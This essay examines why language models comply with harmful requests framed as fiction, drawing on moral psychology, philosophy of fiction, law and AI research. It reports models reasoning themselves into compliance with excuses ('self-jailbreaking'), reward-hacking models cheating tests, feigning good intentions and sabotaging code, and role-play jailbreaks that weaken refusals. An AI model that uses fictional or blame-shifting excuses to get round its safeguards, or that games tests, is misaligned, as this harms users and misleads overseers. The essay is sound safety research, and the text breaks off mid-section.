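# Fictional licensing and displaced responsibility in the reasoning of language models

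## What does the hypothesis say, and what would make it true?

Fictional licence is the norm that content is permissible because it is part of a fiction. For example, a crime novelist can write out a blackmail letter in full without readers holding the novelist responsible for blackmail. Language models sometimes refuse a harmful request but answer the same request when it is placed inside a story. One explanation is that the models learned fictional licence from the human writing in their training data and rely on it when they comply. A closely related explanation is that the model treats the user or a character, rather than itself, as responsible for the content.

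In an invented and fairly harmless case, a pupil asks a model for a note to the school, in a parent's name, excusing an absence the parent doesn't know about. The model declines because the note would be a forgery. The pupil then asks for a scene in which a teenager forges such a note, with the full text included. The model writes the scene, and the note in it would fool a school secretary as well as the one it declined to write. The model's reasoning before its answer includes a comment that the note is only for a story.

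Whether that sentence is the reason the model changed course depends on how such models come to refuse anything.

### How a model learns to refuse, and how a story gets round it

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they train it to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles, forum threads and code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah point out in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting a story well requires some representation of what its characters want and believe, and of the author behind them. The product of this stage, called a base model, has been trained on many stories whose characters lie, forge and kill, and on many readers' responses to them. If human writing carries the norm that authors are not to blame for what their characters do, a model would have learned it during pre-training.

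A base model continues text and does not reliably behave as an assistant. In post-training, developers feed it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it towards the replies they want. One common method rewards replies that human raters like and penalises those they dislike. Developers also use this stage to teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Marks and colleagues favour the view that post-training selects and refines one character from the many that the model can already simulate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that, on this view, an assistant pieced together from fragments of many speakers would inherit the values in those fragments, including some that no developer intended. These could include a habit of excusing whatever happens in a story.

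Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate reasoning before answering, which helps with hard problems in mathematics, coding and science. The model generates this text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, in the same way as the answer, one small piece of text after another. A chat model without a trace must settle on refusal or compliance before the first word of its reply. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) explains that a reasoning model could do so before the trace begins, during the trace, or in the transition from trace to answer. Nothing guarantees that the trace mentions what produced the answer. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which it does.

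A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Many of those models now resist most of the techniques the report lists, but attackers keep finding new ones. One family of jailbreaks uses a fictional frame, which presents the request as part of a story, a role or an imagined case.

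Such frames seldom consist of fiction alone. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, divided four role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario, and a closing part with the task, rules and output instructions. They tried every combination of the three and found that the effect of one part depended on which others were present. A part that had little effect by itself could matter a good deal when combined with others. The pupil's second request also mixes fiction with instructions, since it supplies Tom and tells the model to give the note in full. When a model complies with a prompt like this, the story may be only part of the reason.

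### Three claims in one

The hypothesis bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

1. The model learned the norm. It absorbed from human text the idea that content is permissible because it belongs to a fiction.
2. The trace expresses the norm. When the model complies with a harmful request, it writes an excuse on those lines, meaning a sentence that presents the compliance as acceptable.
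3. The expressed excuse causes the compliance. Had the sentence not been there, the model would have refused, or would have refused more often.

Suppose the first claim is true of the model that wrote Tom's note. If asked whether a novelist does wrong by printing a forged letter, the model would answer no, as most readers would. Its trace before writing the scene could still cover only how parents phrase such notes and how long the scene should be, without expressing the norm, even though the model has it.

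Suppose the trace does contain the sentence about a story. An experimenter might delete it, let the model continue from there, and get the same note, which would mean the excuse was present but did not affect the result. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) documents a related case in models that had further training on subjects such as mathematics and code. These models reason their way into answering harmful requests that come with no frame, for instance by supposing that the user may want material for a story. Adding a little safety reasoning to the training data made one such model refuse nearly everything it should, but around 37% of its safe answers still followed a trace containing an excuse. A model can therefore write down a reason for complying and then not comply, though the 37% covers excuses of every type, including charitable guesses about the user's job, and is not a rate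 for fictional excuses alone.

The third claim can also hold without the first. Developers often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a practice called distillation, and the small model may pick up the larger one's patterns of reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that certain opening sentences in a reasoning trace were associated with refusal or compliance in much the same way in two models distilled from the same teacher. A sentence about stories could likewise push a model toward compliance because the two were linked in its teacher's traces, even if the model had learned nothing from novels about who is to blame for what.

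### The act is fine, or the act is someone else's

The excuse comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. In the first, fictional licence, the model denies that the act is wrong here. It might write that the note is part of a story, so producing it is not forgery. In the second, displacement of responsibility, the model might write that the pupil asked for the note and will have to answer for what happens to it. The term comes from the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of how people switch off self-blame. A model can use this second excuse while accepting that something wrong is going on, just as a clerk who stamps a false document on a manager's orders can admit that the document is false.

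Fictional licence and displaced responsibility respond differently to changes in the request. If Tom is removed and the pupil promises to accept all the blame, the model can still displace responsibility, but it has no fiction to license the forgery. If Tom is restored and the pupil insists that the model alone will answer for the note, the fictional licence remains, but the model can no longer displace responsibility onto the user. Tom complicates the distinction slightly because he is part of a fiction and also a person to whom the model can assign the forgery. A trace that only remarks that Tom is the forger could fit either category, so a reader of traces would have to leave some cases undecided.

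The model may also make a related excuse, guessing that the pupil is really a novelist, or a teacher preparing a lesson on forged notes. This makes the request look innocent by changing the supposed facts about who is asking, without appealing to a norm about fiction or shifting blame. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark that labels harmful behaviours in reasoning traces, gives this move its own code and calls its conclusion a "permission slip". It has separate codes for recasting the task as harmless, which is where fictional licence would fall, and for adopting a persona. "Perhaps the user is writing a novel" is both a guess about the user and an appeal to fiction, so a study that files every such sentence under fiction will overcount fictional licence.

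### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Four rival accounts fit the forged note too, and none of them needs the model to have learned a norm about authors and blame.

A fictional frame may stop the model from recognising that it is producing a usable forgery. Alternatively, the model may recognise the harm, but the frame weakens the link between recognising it and refusing. Chowdhury and colleagues call that link the safety relay. In their successful attacks, the model's internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests while it was reading them, but the difference faded at the point where the answer begins. For the prompts they tested, this favours the weakened link over a failure to recognise harm.

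A simpler possibility is that the model is following instructions or playing a character. It writes the scene because the pupil asked for one, and it has Tom forge notes because that fits his character. If the assistant is itself a character that the model enacts, as Marks and colleagues suggest, the model might need no excuse to switch to another.

The last rival explanation is that the model writes the excuse after the decision. On this view, it was going to comply anyway, and a sentence about stories is a likely continuation of a text that leads to compliance. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined when the outcome became fixed, using prompts on which the trace clearly drove it. In a small distilled model, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence of the trace, while in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B it took shape more gradually. An excuse in the tenth sentence would therefore come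 too late to matter in many of the distilled model's traces, but could still matter in those of GPT-OSS-20B.

Not all of these accounts fully conflict with the hypothesis. An excuse might work by making the model represent the request as less harmful, in which case the third claim and the hidden-harm account would both be right. Yong and Bach have some evidence for this combination from one model of modest size. In a trace that they followed sentence by sentence, the internal signal of harmfulness weakened as the excuses accumulated, and when they artificially strengthened the signal in a larger set of cases, the model returned to refusing. The model produced these excuses itself, without a frame in the prompt. The after-the-fact account contradicts the third claim but is compatible with the first two.

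### What would count for and against each claim

The most direct support for the first claim would be a base model that already treats harmful content as more acceptable inside a fiction, before any post-training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that internal directions corresponding to character traits were present within the first 0.22% of the pre-training of OLMo-3, an open model, and remained largely effective for steering the finished assistant. The study covered four traits, and researchers could extend it to a norm about fiction. If the norm appeared only after post-training, that would count against the claim, because it could then have come from the developers' own examples of acceptable creative writing.

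Reluctance to write villains would also be some evidence against the hypothesis. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that leading models portray antagonists markedly less faithfully than benevolent characters, and struggle most with traits such as deceit and manipulation. A model with a broad and active licence for fiction should portray a liar as faithfully as a saint. However, the paper attributes the failure to a conflict with safety training, and a model that had learned the norm and then had it partly trained out would behave the same way. The result is therefore evidence against a strong licence in finished models, but reveals little about what they learned before safety training.

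The second claim can be tested by reading traces. It gains support if models regularly appeal to fiction when they comply with harmful requests framed as fiction, and do so more often than when they refuse them. The appeal has to present the fiction as a reason to comply. A model that writes that the user wants a scene with a forged note is only describing the task, but if it adds that the note is therefore all right, it is making an excuse. Traces that lead to compliance without such an appeal, or with a different justification, count against the second claim. They don't count against the first, because a model may act on something that doesn't appear in its trace.

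If the third claim is true, compliance should fall when experimenters remove the excuse from a trace and keep the rest fixed, and rise when they add the excuse to a trace that lacked it. If neither happens, the claim is doubtful. Yamaguchi and colleagues showed, in four open models, that which trace a model happens to write affects whether it refuses. The third claim requires at least this, but a trace contains many sentences besides the excuse, and any of them could be responsible. Even a clear negative result would not rule out one version of the hypothesis. The story in the prompt might trigger the learned norm directly, with the sentence in the trace as a by-product, and editing the trace would not reveal this.

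## What do people hold about fiction and responsibility for harm?

People have many ways of excusing harm, and only some of them involve stories. The best-known list is Albert Bandura's account of moral disengagement, which includes displacement of responsibility. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, Bandura (1999) observes that people hold standards of right and wrong and condemn themselves when they break them. Expecting this self-blame usually holds them back. But self-blame isn't guaranteed, and people can prevent it without changing their standards, which is why people with ordinary consciences can take part in terrible things.

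Bandura describes eight of these mechanisms. Three change how a person sees the act, two make it less clear who is responsible for it, one concerns the damage it does, and two concern the victim.

| Mechanism | What the person tells himself | An example from Bandura |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | The harm serves a good cause | Soldiers see killing as a way to save others from subjugation |
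| Euphemistic labelling | The act has a milder name | Dead civilians become "collateral damage" |
| Advantageous comparison | Others have done worse | Supporters of a lawless politician cite the offences of past rivals |
| Displacement of responsibility | Whoever gave the order must answer for it | Nazi camp commandants claim that they only carried out orders |
| Diffusion of responsibility | So many people took part that nobody is to blame | A guard at executions only straps down the prisoner's legs |
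| Disregard or distortion of consequences | The harm is small, doubtful or out of sight | An arms dealer avoids learning how his customers will use the weapons |
| Dehumanisation | The victim is less than human | Greek torturers call their victims "worms" |
| Attribution of blame | The victim brought it on himself | One side in a conflict presents the other's defensive act as the provocation |

Bandura's categories do not include fiction. He mentions entertainment as an example of euphemism, because television companies sell brutality as "action and adventure". Someone who says "it is only a story" could be giving an act a milder name or denying that it has consequences, so anyone who sorts model traces by Bandura's categories has to choose between the two. The speaker could also be right that nothing bad is happening, in which case there is no self-blame to suppress.

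Several of the mechanisms, including justification, displacement and blaming the victim, look like pieces of reasoning. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of teaching notes on Bandura's theory, suggests that when one of these leads a person to act, the reasoning probably helped to cause the action and did not only excuse it afterward. A euphemism might work without any reasoning, just by changing what the person notices. This account is a plausible reading of the theory, not an experimental result.

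### Following orders

Displacement of responsibility is especially relevant to assistant models because they work almost entirely on request. Bandura distinguishes responsibility as a duty to one's superiors from responsibility as answerability for what one's acts do to other people. In his account, the most effective functionary takes the duty seriously but doesn't feel answerable for the harm, since someone who felt neither would work only when supervised.

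Much of the experimental evidence comes from Stanley Milgram, then a psychologist at Yale. *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reports on 40 men from the New Haven area who thought they had joined a study of memory and learning. A rigged draw always made the real volunteer the teacher and Milgram's accomplice, who posed as a second volunteer, the learner. The learner sat strapped to a chair in the next room. The experimenter told the teacher to give a shock for every wrong answer, using a machine with 30 switches that ran from 15 to 450 volts, and to move up one switch each time. The shocks were fake, but the teachers believed they were real. The learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, and after that he gave no sign. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four fixed prompts, starting with a polite request to continue and ending with the statement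 that the teacher had no other choice.

Twenty-six of the 40 men continued to 450 volts, and nobody stopped before 300. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the set-up had guessed, on average, that 1.2% of people would reach 450 volts. Milgram's later essay *The Perils of Obedience* gives a similar figure, 25 out of 40, for a version in which the victim first demands to be let out at 150 volts.

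It is less clear than Bandura suggests that displaced responsibility explains these results. He writes that Milgram told participants he took full responsibility for the consequences, but the script in Milgram's 1963 paper contains no such promise. The closest it includes is an assurance that the shocks cause no permanent damage, which plays down the consequences without settling who is responsible for them. Milgram's explanations in that paper include Yale's reputation, the worthy purpose of the research, the learner's apparent consent and the fairness of the draw. He argued only later, in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), that obedient people come to see themselves as instruments of the authority and stop feeling responsible for what they do. That may be right, but belief in a good cause could have produced the same results.

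The men's distress also fits poorly with Bandura's account, because people who have switched off self-blame should be fairly calm. Some of the obedient men were calm, but many sweated, trembled and stuttered, and some condemned the experiment aloud while continuing with it. The distressed men had disengaged only partly, if at all.

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and the share of people who obeyed varied widely. In the versions that Bandura compares, obedience rose with the legitimacy and closeness of the person giving the orders, as displacement would predict. It also fell as the victim's suffering became easier to see and hear, even though the experimenter had just as much authority. Bandura complains that people seldom mention this second pattern, in which most participants refused once they had to inflict the pain directly and watch its effects. The basic finding does not seem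 to be limited to the 1960s. Jerry Burger repeated part of the procedure in 2009 and found obedience of about 70%, according to Info Nexus' *The Milgram Obedience Experiment*, an online summary. But he stopped everyone at 150 volts, so we don't know how many would have continued to the maximum shock.

Bandura adds that authorities outside the laboratory rarely accept blame so openly. They hint at what they want and avoid learning the details so that they can deny responsibility for the result later. A user who tells a model "I take full responsibility" is offering to accept blame more openly than most human bosses do.

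### "It is only a game"

Violent video games are a good place to study fictional licence because players carry out the violence themselves and know it is not real. In *It's Okay to Shoot a Character*, Hartmann and Vorderer (2010) ran two 2×2 experiments to test whether cues in a game's story and gameplay that make violence seem acceptable would reduce players' guilt and bad feelings, which would otherwise spoil their enjoyment.

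According to the media researcher Daniel Shafer's summary of the results, disengagement cues both increased and decreased enjoyment, and playing the bad guy made players feel worse. The last finding is hard to reconcile with the view that anything is morally acceptable in a game. If knowing that it was a game settled the moral question, it should not have mattered which side the player was on.

Hartmann later built a model to explain why it does matter, set out in *The “Moral Disengagement in Violent Videogames” model*. According to the model, players automatically feel present in the game's world and may feel that they are hurting social beings, even though they know better. If the characters seem to have minds, players may give them some moral standing, and unjustified violence against them can then cause discomfort. On this account, knowing that it is only a game only partly prevents the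 discomfort, so games made for entertainment tend to have stories that justify the violence.

A more recent online experiment with 313 people supports the idea that a fictional setting does not remove all unease. In *Game Violence and Moral Distress*, Wagener and Melzer (2024) found that participants who watched a clip from a violent game or read a violent text reported more moral distress than those who watched a non-violent video. However, participants only watched or read, and players who carry out the violence themselves might react differently.

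In *A Conceptual Critique of the Use of Moral Disengagement Theory in Research*, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen argues that research applying the theory to violent games starts from a mistake. Moral disengagement means misrepresenting an immoral act so that it seems justified, but a game that represents violence isn't thereby misrepresenting it. Someone shooting zombies in a game has no moral concern about them to disengage.

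This objection seems right for the zombies and less convincing for players who feel guilty. It is also relevant to what a model could have learned from human writing, where people use "it is only a story" both to quiet a guilty conscience and to state a fact when their conscience was never troubled.

### Depicting a wrong and approving of it

Most readers do not think worse of Shakespeare because Macbeth murders a king. The philosopher Richard Moran imagined a version of the play in which the murder is regrettable only because it disturbed Macbeth's sleep. Readers might think worse of Shakespeare for that version because, although the facts of the killing are the same, they would be expected to share an attitude they reject.

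The ordinary licence for fiction covers depicting a wrong much better than it covers endorsing one. David Hume drew this distinction in 1757. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* recounts that he had no trouble with princesses who fetch water or with old poets' mistaken beliefs, but objected when a poem described vicious conduct without any mark of blame. He was prepared to excuse the poet because of the manners of the age, but he could not enjoy the work.

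Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, asked why readers find morally deviant worlds so much harder to imagine than physically strange ones. An author can make cars fly and mice talk just by saying so. But if the author writes that a mother did the right thing in killing her baby because it was a girl, most readers will accept that the killing happened in the story but not that it was right. They take the moral claim as the narrator's opinion, which Gendler calls a doubling of the narrator.

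Her explanation is based on how readers carry facts between a story and the real world. Readers of realistic fiction import facts that the author leaves out, such as the laws of physics. They also export what they learn, as when a reader of a hospital novel may learn a true fact about thyroid disease. When a story praises infanticide, readers suspect that the author wants them to export the praise too, and they are unwilling to accept it.

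Other philosophers think that readers are unable, not just unwilling, to imagine that a wrong act is right because a story says so. Kendall Walton argues that whether an act is wrong depends on facts about the act, and that people cannot really imagine this dependence working differently. Kathleen Stock thinks readers lack context. They would find it easier to accept a story that approves of killing a baby girl, in her view, if it said that girls in that town faced unspeakable slavery. Cain Todd doubts that there is any special puzzle, since readers with different values will balk at different things.

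In *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, Liao, Strohminger and Sripada tested how readers' refusal to imagine a claim differs from their refusal to accept it as true within the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they found the two reactions correlated. The causes are still disputed, but none of these accounts gives an author unlimited power to make things acceptable by putting them in a story.

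### When "nobody gets hurt" is not enough

Video game players often commit virtual murder and think it permissible. *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma* (2015) gives the usual reason, that no one is harmed in the way that real murder harms someone. Virtual paedophilia harms no real child in that way either, yet many people find it disturbing and wrong even though they accept virtual murder. In *The gamer's dilemma*, Luck (2009) challenges players to find a morally relevant difference between the two. Without one, they must either accept both or condemn both. This is a problem for the view that fictional wrongs are permissible because they have no victims, since that reason applies equally to both acts.

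Some philosophers condemn both. *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?* argues that virtual murder is wrong too, whether or not games make people more violent. *How to (dis)solve the Gamer’s Dilemma* (2020) puts more weight on how a simulation is built than on what it shows, and singles out simulations that feel almost real to the person inside them. Purpose also matters. A government classifier who plays an abhorrent game only to rate it seems to do nothing wrong.

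Christopher Bartel's reply to Luck's problem is the most useful one here. As IEET's *The Gamer's Dilemma* explains it, Bartel holds that virtual paedophilia is an instance of child pornography and that virtual murder is not. On this view, some depictions are themselves examples of something prohibited. Whether or not this solves Luck's problem, the same distinction appears in more ordinary cases. The full text of a forged school note is still a forged school note when it is printed inside a story, although a description of a murder is not a murder.

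### A method that works outside the book

The most serious limit on the licence concerns what readers can do with a text after they close it. An American court considered this in a case about *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that Paladin Press published in 1983 under the pseudonym Rex Feral. Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to kill his family, and in March 1993 Perry murdered Horn's former wife, their disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. According to FindLaw's *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, Perry had followed many of the book's instructions. The victims' relatives sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders.

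Paladin relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. To get a ruling on that question alone, it accepted certain facts for the purposes of the lawsuit, including that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders. The trial court still ruled in its favour. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court found the book morally repugnant but not incitement, since nothing in it commanded anyone to kill immediately and Perry had bought it a year before the murders.

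In 1997 a federal appeals court reversed that decision. The judges distinguished abstract advocacy of crime, which the First Amendment protects, from detailed instructions intended to help criminals. A person may argue that breaking the law is justified, but can't defend giving a would-be killer a working plan on the grounds that the plan is only words.

The publisher's intention mattered a lot in this reasoning. The judges accepted that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely foresaw, or even knew, that someone could misuse a book, because otherwise many innocent authors would have reason to worry. They gave less weight to statements of innocent purpose, which do little to protect a text that has hardly any harmless use. Paladin's catalogue described *Hit Man* as for academic study only, but the court thought a jury could easily take this as sarcasm meant to attract buyers.

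No jury decided whether Paladin was liable. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case* reports that the publisher's insurer would not risk a trial. Paladin withdrew the book. The book opens with a moral justification of the kind Bandura describes, claiming that hit men meet a need in society. Kahler (2025), in *The Florida Divorcée's Guide to Murder*, identifies its author as Gayle McCool, by then a great-grandmother of 77, and reports that she had struggled with guilt for decades. Her guilt seems to have persisted even though she had killed no one and a reader had made his own decision to act on what she wrote.

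*Hit Man* was a manual, so the case did not decide what would happen if the same instructions appeared in a novel. A novelist would probably have a much better defence, because a jury could believe that the purpose was to tell a story. But the instructions would work just as well, and *Hit Man* advised its readers to search crime fiction for ideas. In Gendler's terms, readers can export a working method from a story, like the fact about thyroid disease. Someone could use that method to kill a real person, even though the death in the story is fictional.

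The ordinary licence therefore only frees an author from blame for what the characters do. Readers still have to look at what a passage contains to judge whether it gives someone the means to do harm. A blackmail letter in a crime novel usually names an invented victim and an invented secret, so a blackmailer could do little with it. But someone could use the note in the pupil's story about Tom after changing only the name. The scene would work without the note's full text, since a writer can say that Tom forged a convincing note and move on to what happened at school.

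This makes the first claim of the hypothesis harder to test, because compliance with a fictional frame is weak evidence that a model holds the human norm as people hold it. A model that had learned the norm with its limits would write about Tom's forgery but leave out the usable note. A model that supplies the note because the request was for a story has at most learned the permission without the exceptions, or learned both and failed to apply the exceptions. A better test would check whether the model treats stories that only depict a harm differently from stories that also supply the means.

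## Did models learn this norm, and from where?

A language model could have learned fictional licence from three sources: the human writing it read during pre-training, the rules its developers taught it afterwards, and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs that succeed at a task. Each source would probably produce a different version of the licence. Human writing contains the permission along with its exceptions, such as the one for working methods. A developer's rule covers whatever the developer thought to write down. Rewarding finished tasks would reinforce any sentence that tends to come before success, without moral limits.

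### The model as a player of characters

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a chatbot as a system that plays a part. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start, but a model can play without picking one, by giving answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user reruns the final step, the model may reveal a different object that fits just as well. On their account, the model keeps many possible characters open, and the conversation narrows them down.

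On this account, when the pupil asks for a scene about Tom, the model switches from continuing a dialogue between a careful assistant and a child to continuing a piece of fiction. Novelists rarely interrupt a scene to refuse, so a refusal becomes unlikely. The model only needs to have learned what fiction usually looks like, not a norm about blame.

To learn the norm, the model would also have to be trained on discussions of who is to blame, which are common in book reviews, essays on *Macbeth*, arguments about violent games and reports on the *Hit Man* case. Even a model that had learned from all of these might write Tom's note out of habit.

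Shanahan and his co-authors warned that a chatbot merely playing a character desperate to survive could still do real damage if it had the tools to act.

Marks and colleagues think post-training selects the assistant from characters the model has already learned. If so, a character that resembles a well-read, helpful person may come with that person's opinions about fiction. The OLMo-3 study of character traits makes it more plausible that the norm originated before post-training. But neither work looked at fiction and blame, so they show only that a model could have learned the norm this way.

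### What developers teach

A model may also treat fiction as special because its developer trained it to. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic does the same in what it calls a constitution. Both companies train their models to follow these documents.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody in a conversation can override a "root" rule, but context can override a "guideline" even if the user never mentions that guideline. In the Spec's example, a user lifts the guideline against swearing by asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate, so OpenAI's written rules include a small fictional licence. The Spec also counts creative work among the contexts in which gore or erotica can be appropriate.

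The root rules limit that licence. They include prohibitions on helping with catastrophic or direct physical harm, which still apply in a story. The Spec also bars the model from letting lower-ranking text, including its own earlier messages, change how it interprets a higher-ranking rule. A model that had fully learned this would give no weight to an excuse it had written a few messages earlier.

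OpenAI was already moving towards more creative freedom in February 2025, when its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented intellectual freedom as a principle, under which people should be able to explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, which reorganises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. A fictional frame is part of that context, and it can be honest or misleading.

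Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, under the new version, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. The model also should not get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly, which rules out one way of shifting responsibility to someone else. Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

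The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgement than on ranked rules. It lists help with creative projects among the goods the model should weigh. In its example of a request for a realistic portrayal of a crime, the model has to balance the value of the creative work against the chance that someone will use the information to do harm. The constitution's honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so playing a role that a user has set up does not count as lying.

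Anthropic's policy treats harm that a model causes on its own initiative as worse than harm it causes on instruction, and direct harm as worse than harm that passes through another person's free choice. It also holds that people who give false context to get help take on part of the responsibility for what follows. Anthropic therefore deliberately teaches a limited form of displaced responsibility. When a model's reasoning trace assigns some of the blame to the user, the model may be applying its developer's policy, correctly or not, rather than repeating something from a novel or a war-crimes trial.

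These documents describe what the companies want, and their models may fall short. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. It is also hard to trace a norm to these documents, because the people who wrote them grew up with the ordinary licence for fiction and wrote down much of what they already believed. If a model excuses a novelist but refuses to supply a working method, it could have learned this from the Spec, from human writing in general or from both.

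### Rewards for finishing the task

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to make excuses without teaching it any norm. Developers give the model tasks with checkable results, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. The model tries each task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely, including the reasoning that came before them. Suppose the model hesitates over some tasks and gets no reward for refusing. Traces in which it gives a reason to continue will then get more reward than traces in which it stops, so training will reinforce those reasons whether or not they are good.

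A model that learned to make excuses through this process would appeal to fiction when it could, and otherwise to research, testing or the user's job. It would also ignore the exceptions that people make, because a usable forgery completes the task better than a vague one.

This explanation has two difficulties if taken as complete. Rewarding a model can only strengthen sentences it already sometimes writes, so the excuse must first come from somewhere else, most likely pre-training. Ordinary mathematics and coding tasks also rarely contain anything to refuse, so a habit of getting past obstacles would have to spread from those tasks to harmful requests. Yong and Bach observed self-jailbreaking after this kind of training, which is consistent with such a spread but does not show that the reward caused it.

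The three sources could also work together. Models could learn the excuse from human writing, developers could approve of it in some contexts, and reinforcement learning could extend it to others.

### Permission during training

The best evidence that models respond to what permission means, and not only to the words in a prompt, comes from an experiment on reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded, for instance by making a program's tests report success when the program doesn't work. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the side effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

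Researchers gave a pre-trained model knowledge of ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks that were open to these cheats. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It feigned good intentions, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage code, including code for the research project itself.

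In another version of the experiment, the researchers changed one line of the instructions the model received during training to present the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers call this method inoculation prompting.

The natural reading is that permission changed what the model learned from the same act. If a model cheats against its developers' wishes, training strengthens the traits it associates with being a cheat, and human writing links cheating to other kinds of dishonesty. Cheating with permission is more like bluffing in poker, which people don't treat as a sign that the player is dishonest elsewhere. Because the experiment started from a pre-trained model and not a finished assistant, the model probably drew much of this association from human text. That would be some evidence that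 pre-training is a source of norms about permission.

The model may instead have learned to misbehave only when the line giving permission is present, which would make it look better behaved than it is in tests without the line. Maxime Riché and a co-author raised this concern in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (2026). *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more broadly that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. To the extent that this happened in Anthropic's experiment, the result is weaker evidence about the social meaning of permission.

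Even on the natural reading, the experiment is quite different from the pupil's request. The developers gave the permission and were entitled to give it. It concerned cheating at a coding task, and it affected what the model became over a long period of training. A user who adds a story to a request has no such authority and is trying to change a single answer. The experiment supports the idea that models can distinguish permitted from forbidden versions of an act, which fictional licence requires, but it did not test fiction.

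### When the frame matters more than the topic

*DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) is more useful for studying how a frame affects a single answer. Kanke asked four leading models to deflect a claim with a fallacy (whataboutism, personal attack or red herring) instead of answering it. The 80 claims ranged from plain facts, such as Argentina's victory in the 2022 World Cup, to falsehoods, such as a flat Earth. Kanke put each claim into 15 prompts of seven types and ran each combination five times per model, which produced 23,990 usable answers. Two other language models judged whether each answer was a refusal.

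The choice of claim made little difference. Averaged over models and prompts, the refusal rate ranged from 19.3% for one claim to 30.3% for another. Refusal rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 varied very widely with the type of prompt, as shown below.

| Type of request | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a named fallacy | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| The user is running a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% |
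| The user wants to manipulate an opponent | 66.2% | 99.9% |
| The model is a debate coach who writes examples for students | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| The model chooses one of three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| Deflection with no fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% |
| Deflection with no fallacy named, for a political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% |

The other two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, almost never refused anything, so the frame had few refusals to change. The finding therefore depends on the first two models.

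The debate coach prompt resembles licence in that the same request becomes acceptable once the model has a role with a respectable purpose, but the role is educational and the prompt contains no story. The role also changes the output, with between 89% and 99% of answers under the coach prompts naming the fallacy alongside the example. A labelled example of a personal attack serves a different purpose from the attack itself. Part of the apparent bypass may therefore be a sensible reading of the request, although someone could still copy the example and leave out the label.

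The prompt that lets the model choose a fallacy is a bigger problem for the licence interpretation. It reduced refusal almost as much as the debate coach prompt did, even though it includes no role, good purpose or person to take the blame. Claude usually picked a fallacy, wrote it and then added a disclaimer. A prompt can therefore nearly eliminate refusal without offering an excuse, so a drop in refusal after someone adds a story does not show that the model accepted the story as a justification.

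Kanke suggests that the models respond to surface features of the request, which would fit a theory that safety training teaches them to refuse certain trigger phrases. The frames changed the role, the stated intention and the output format together, so the benchmark can't determine which feature mattered. The small effect of content is also weak evidence that a frame outweighs harm, because the 80 claims differ in topic and truth but not much in harmfulness. A red herring about the World Cup is nearly as harmful as one about the flat Earth. A proper test would have to vary how much harm the answer could do.

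### Lofty reasons

If models learned to justify themselves from human text or from their developers, their moral explanations should reflect that. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his wife. A language model graded the answers on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral reasoning. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those in the middle appeal to social approval and law, and those at the top appeal to rights and universal principles.

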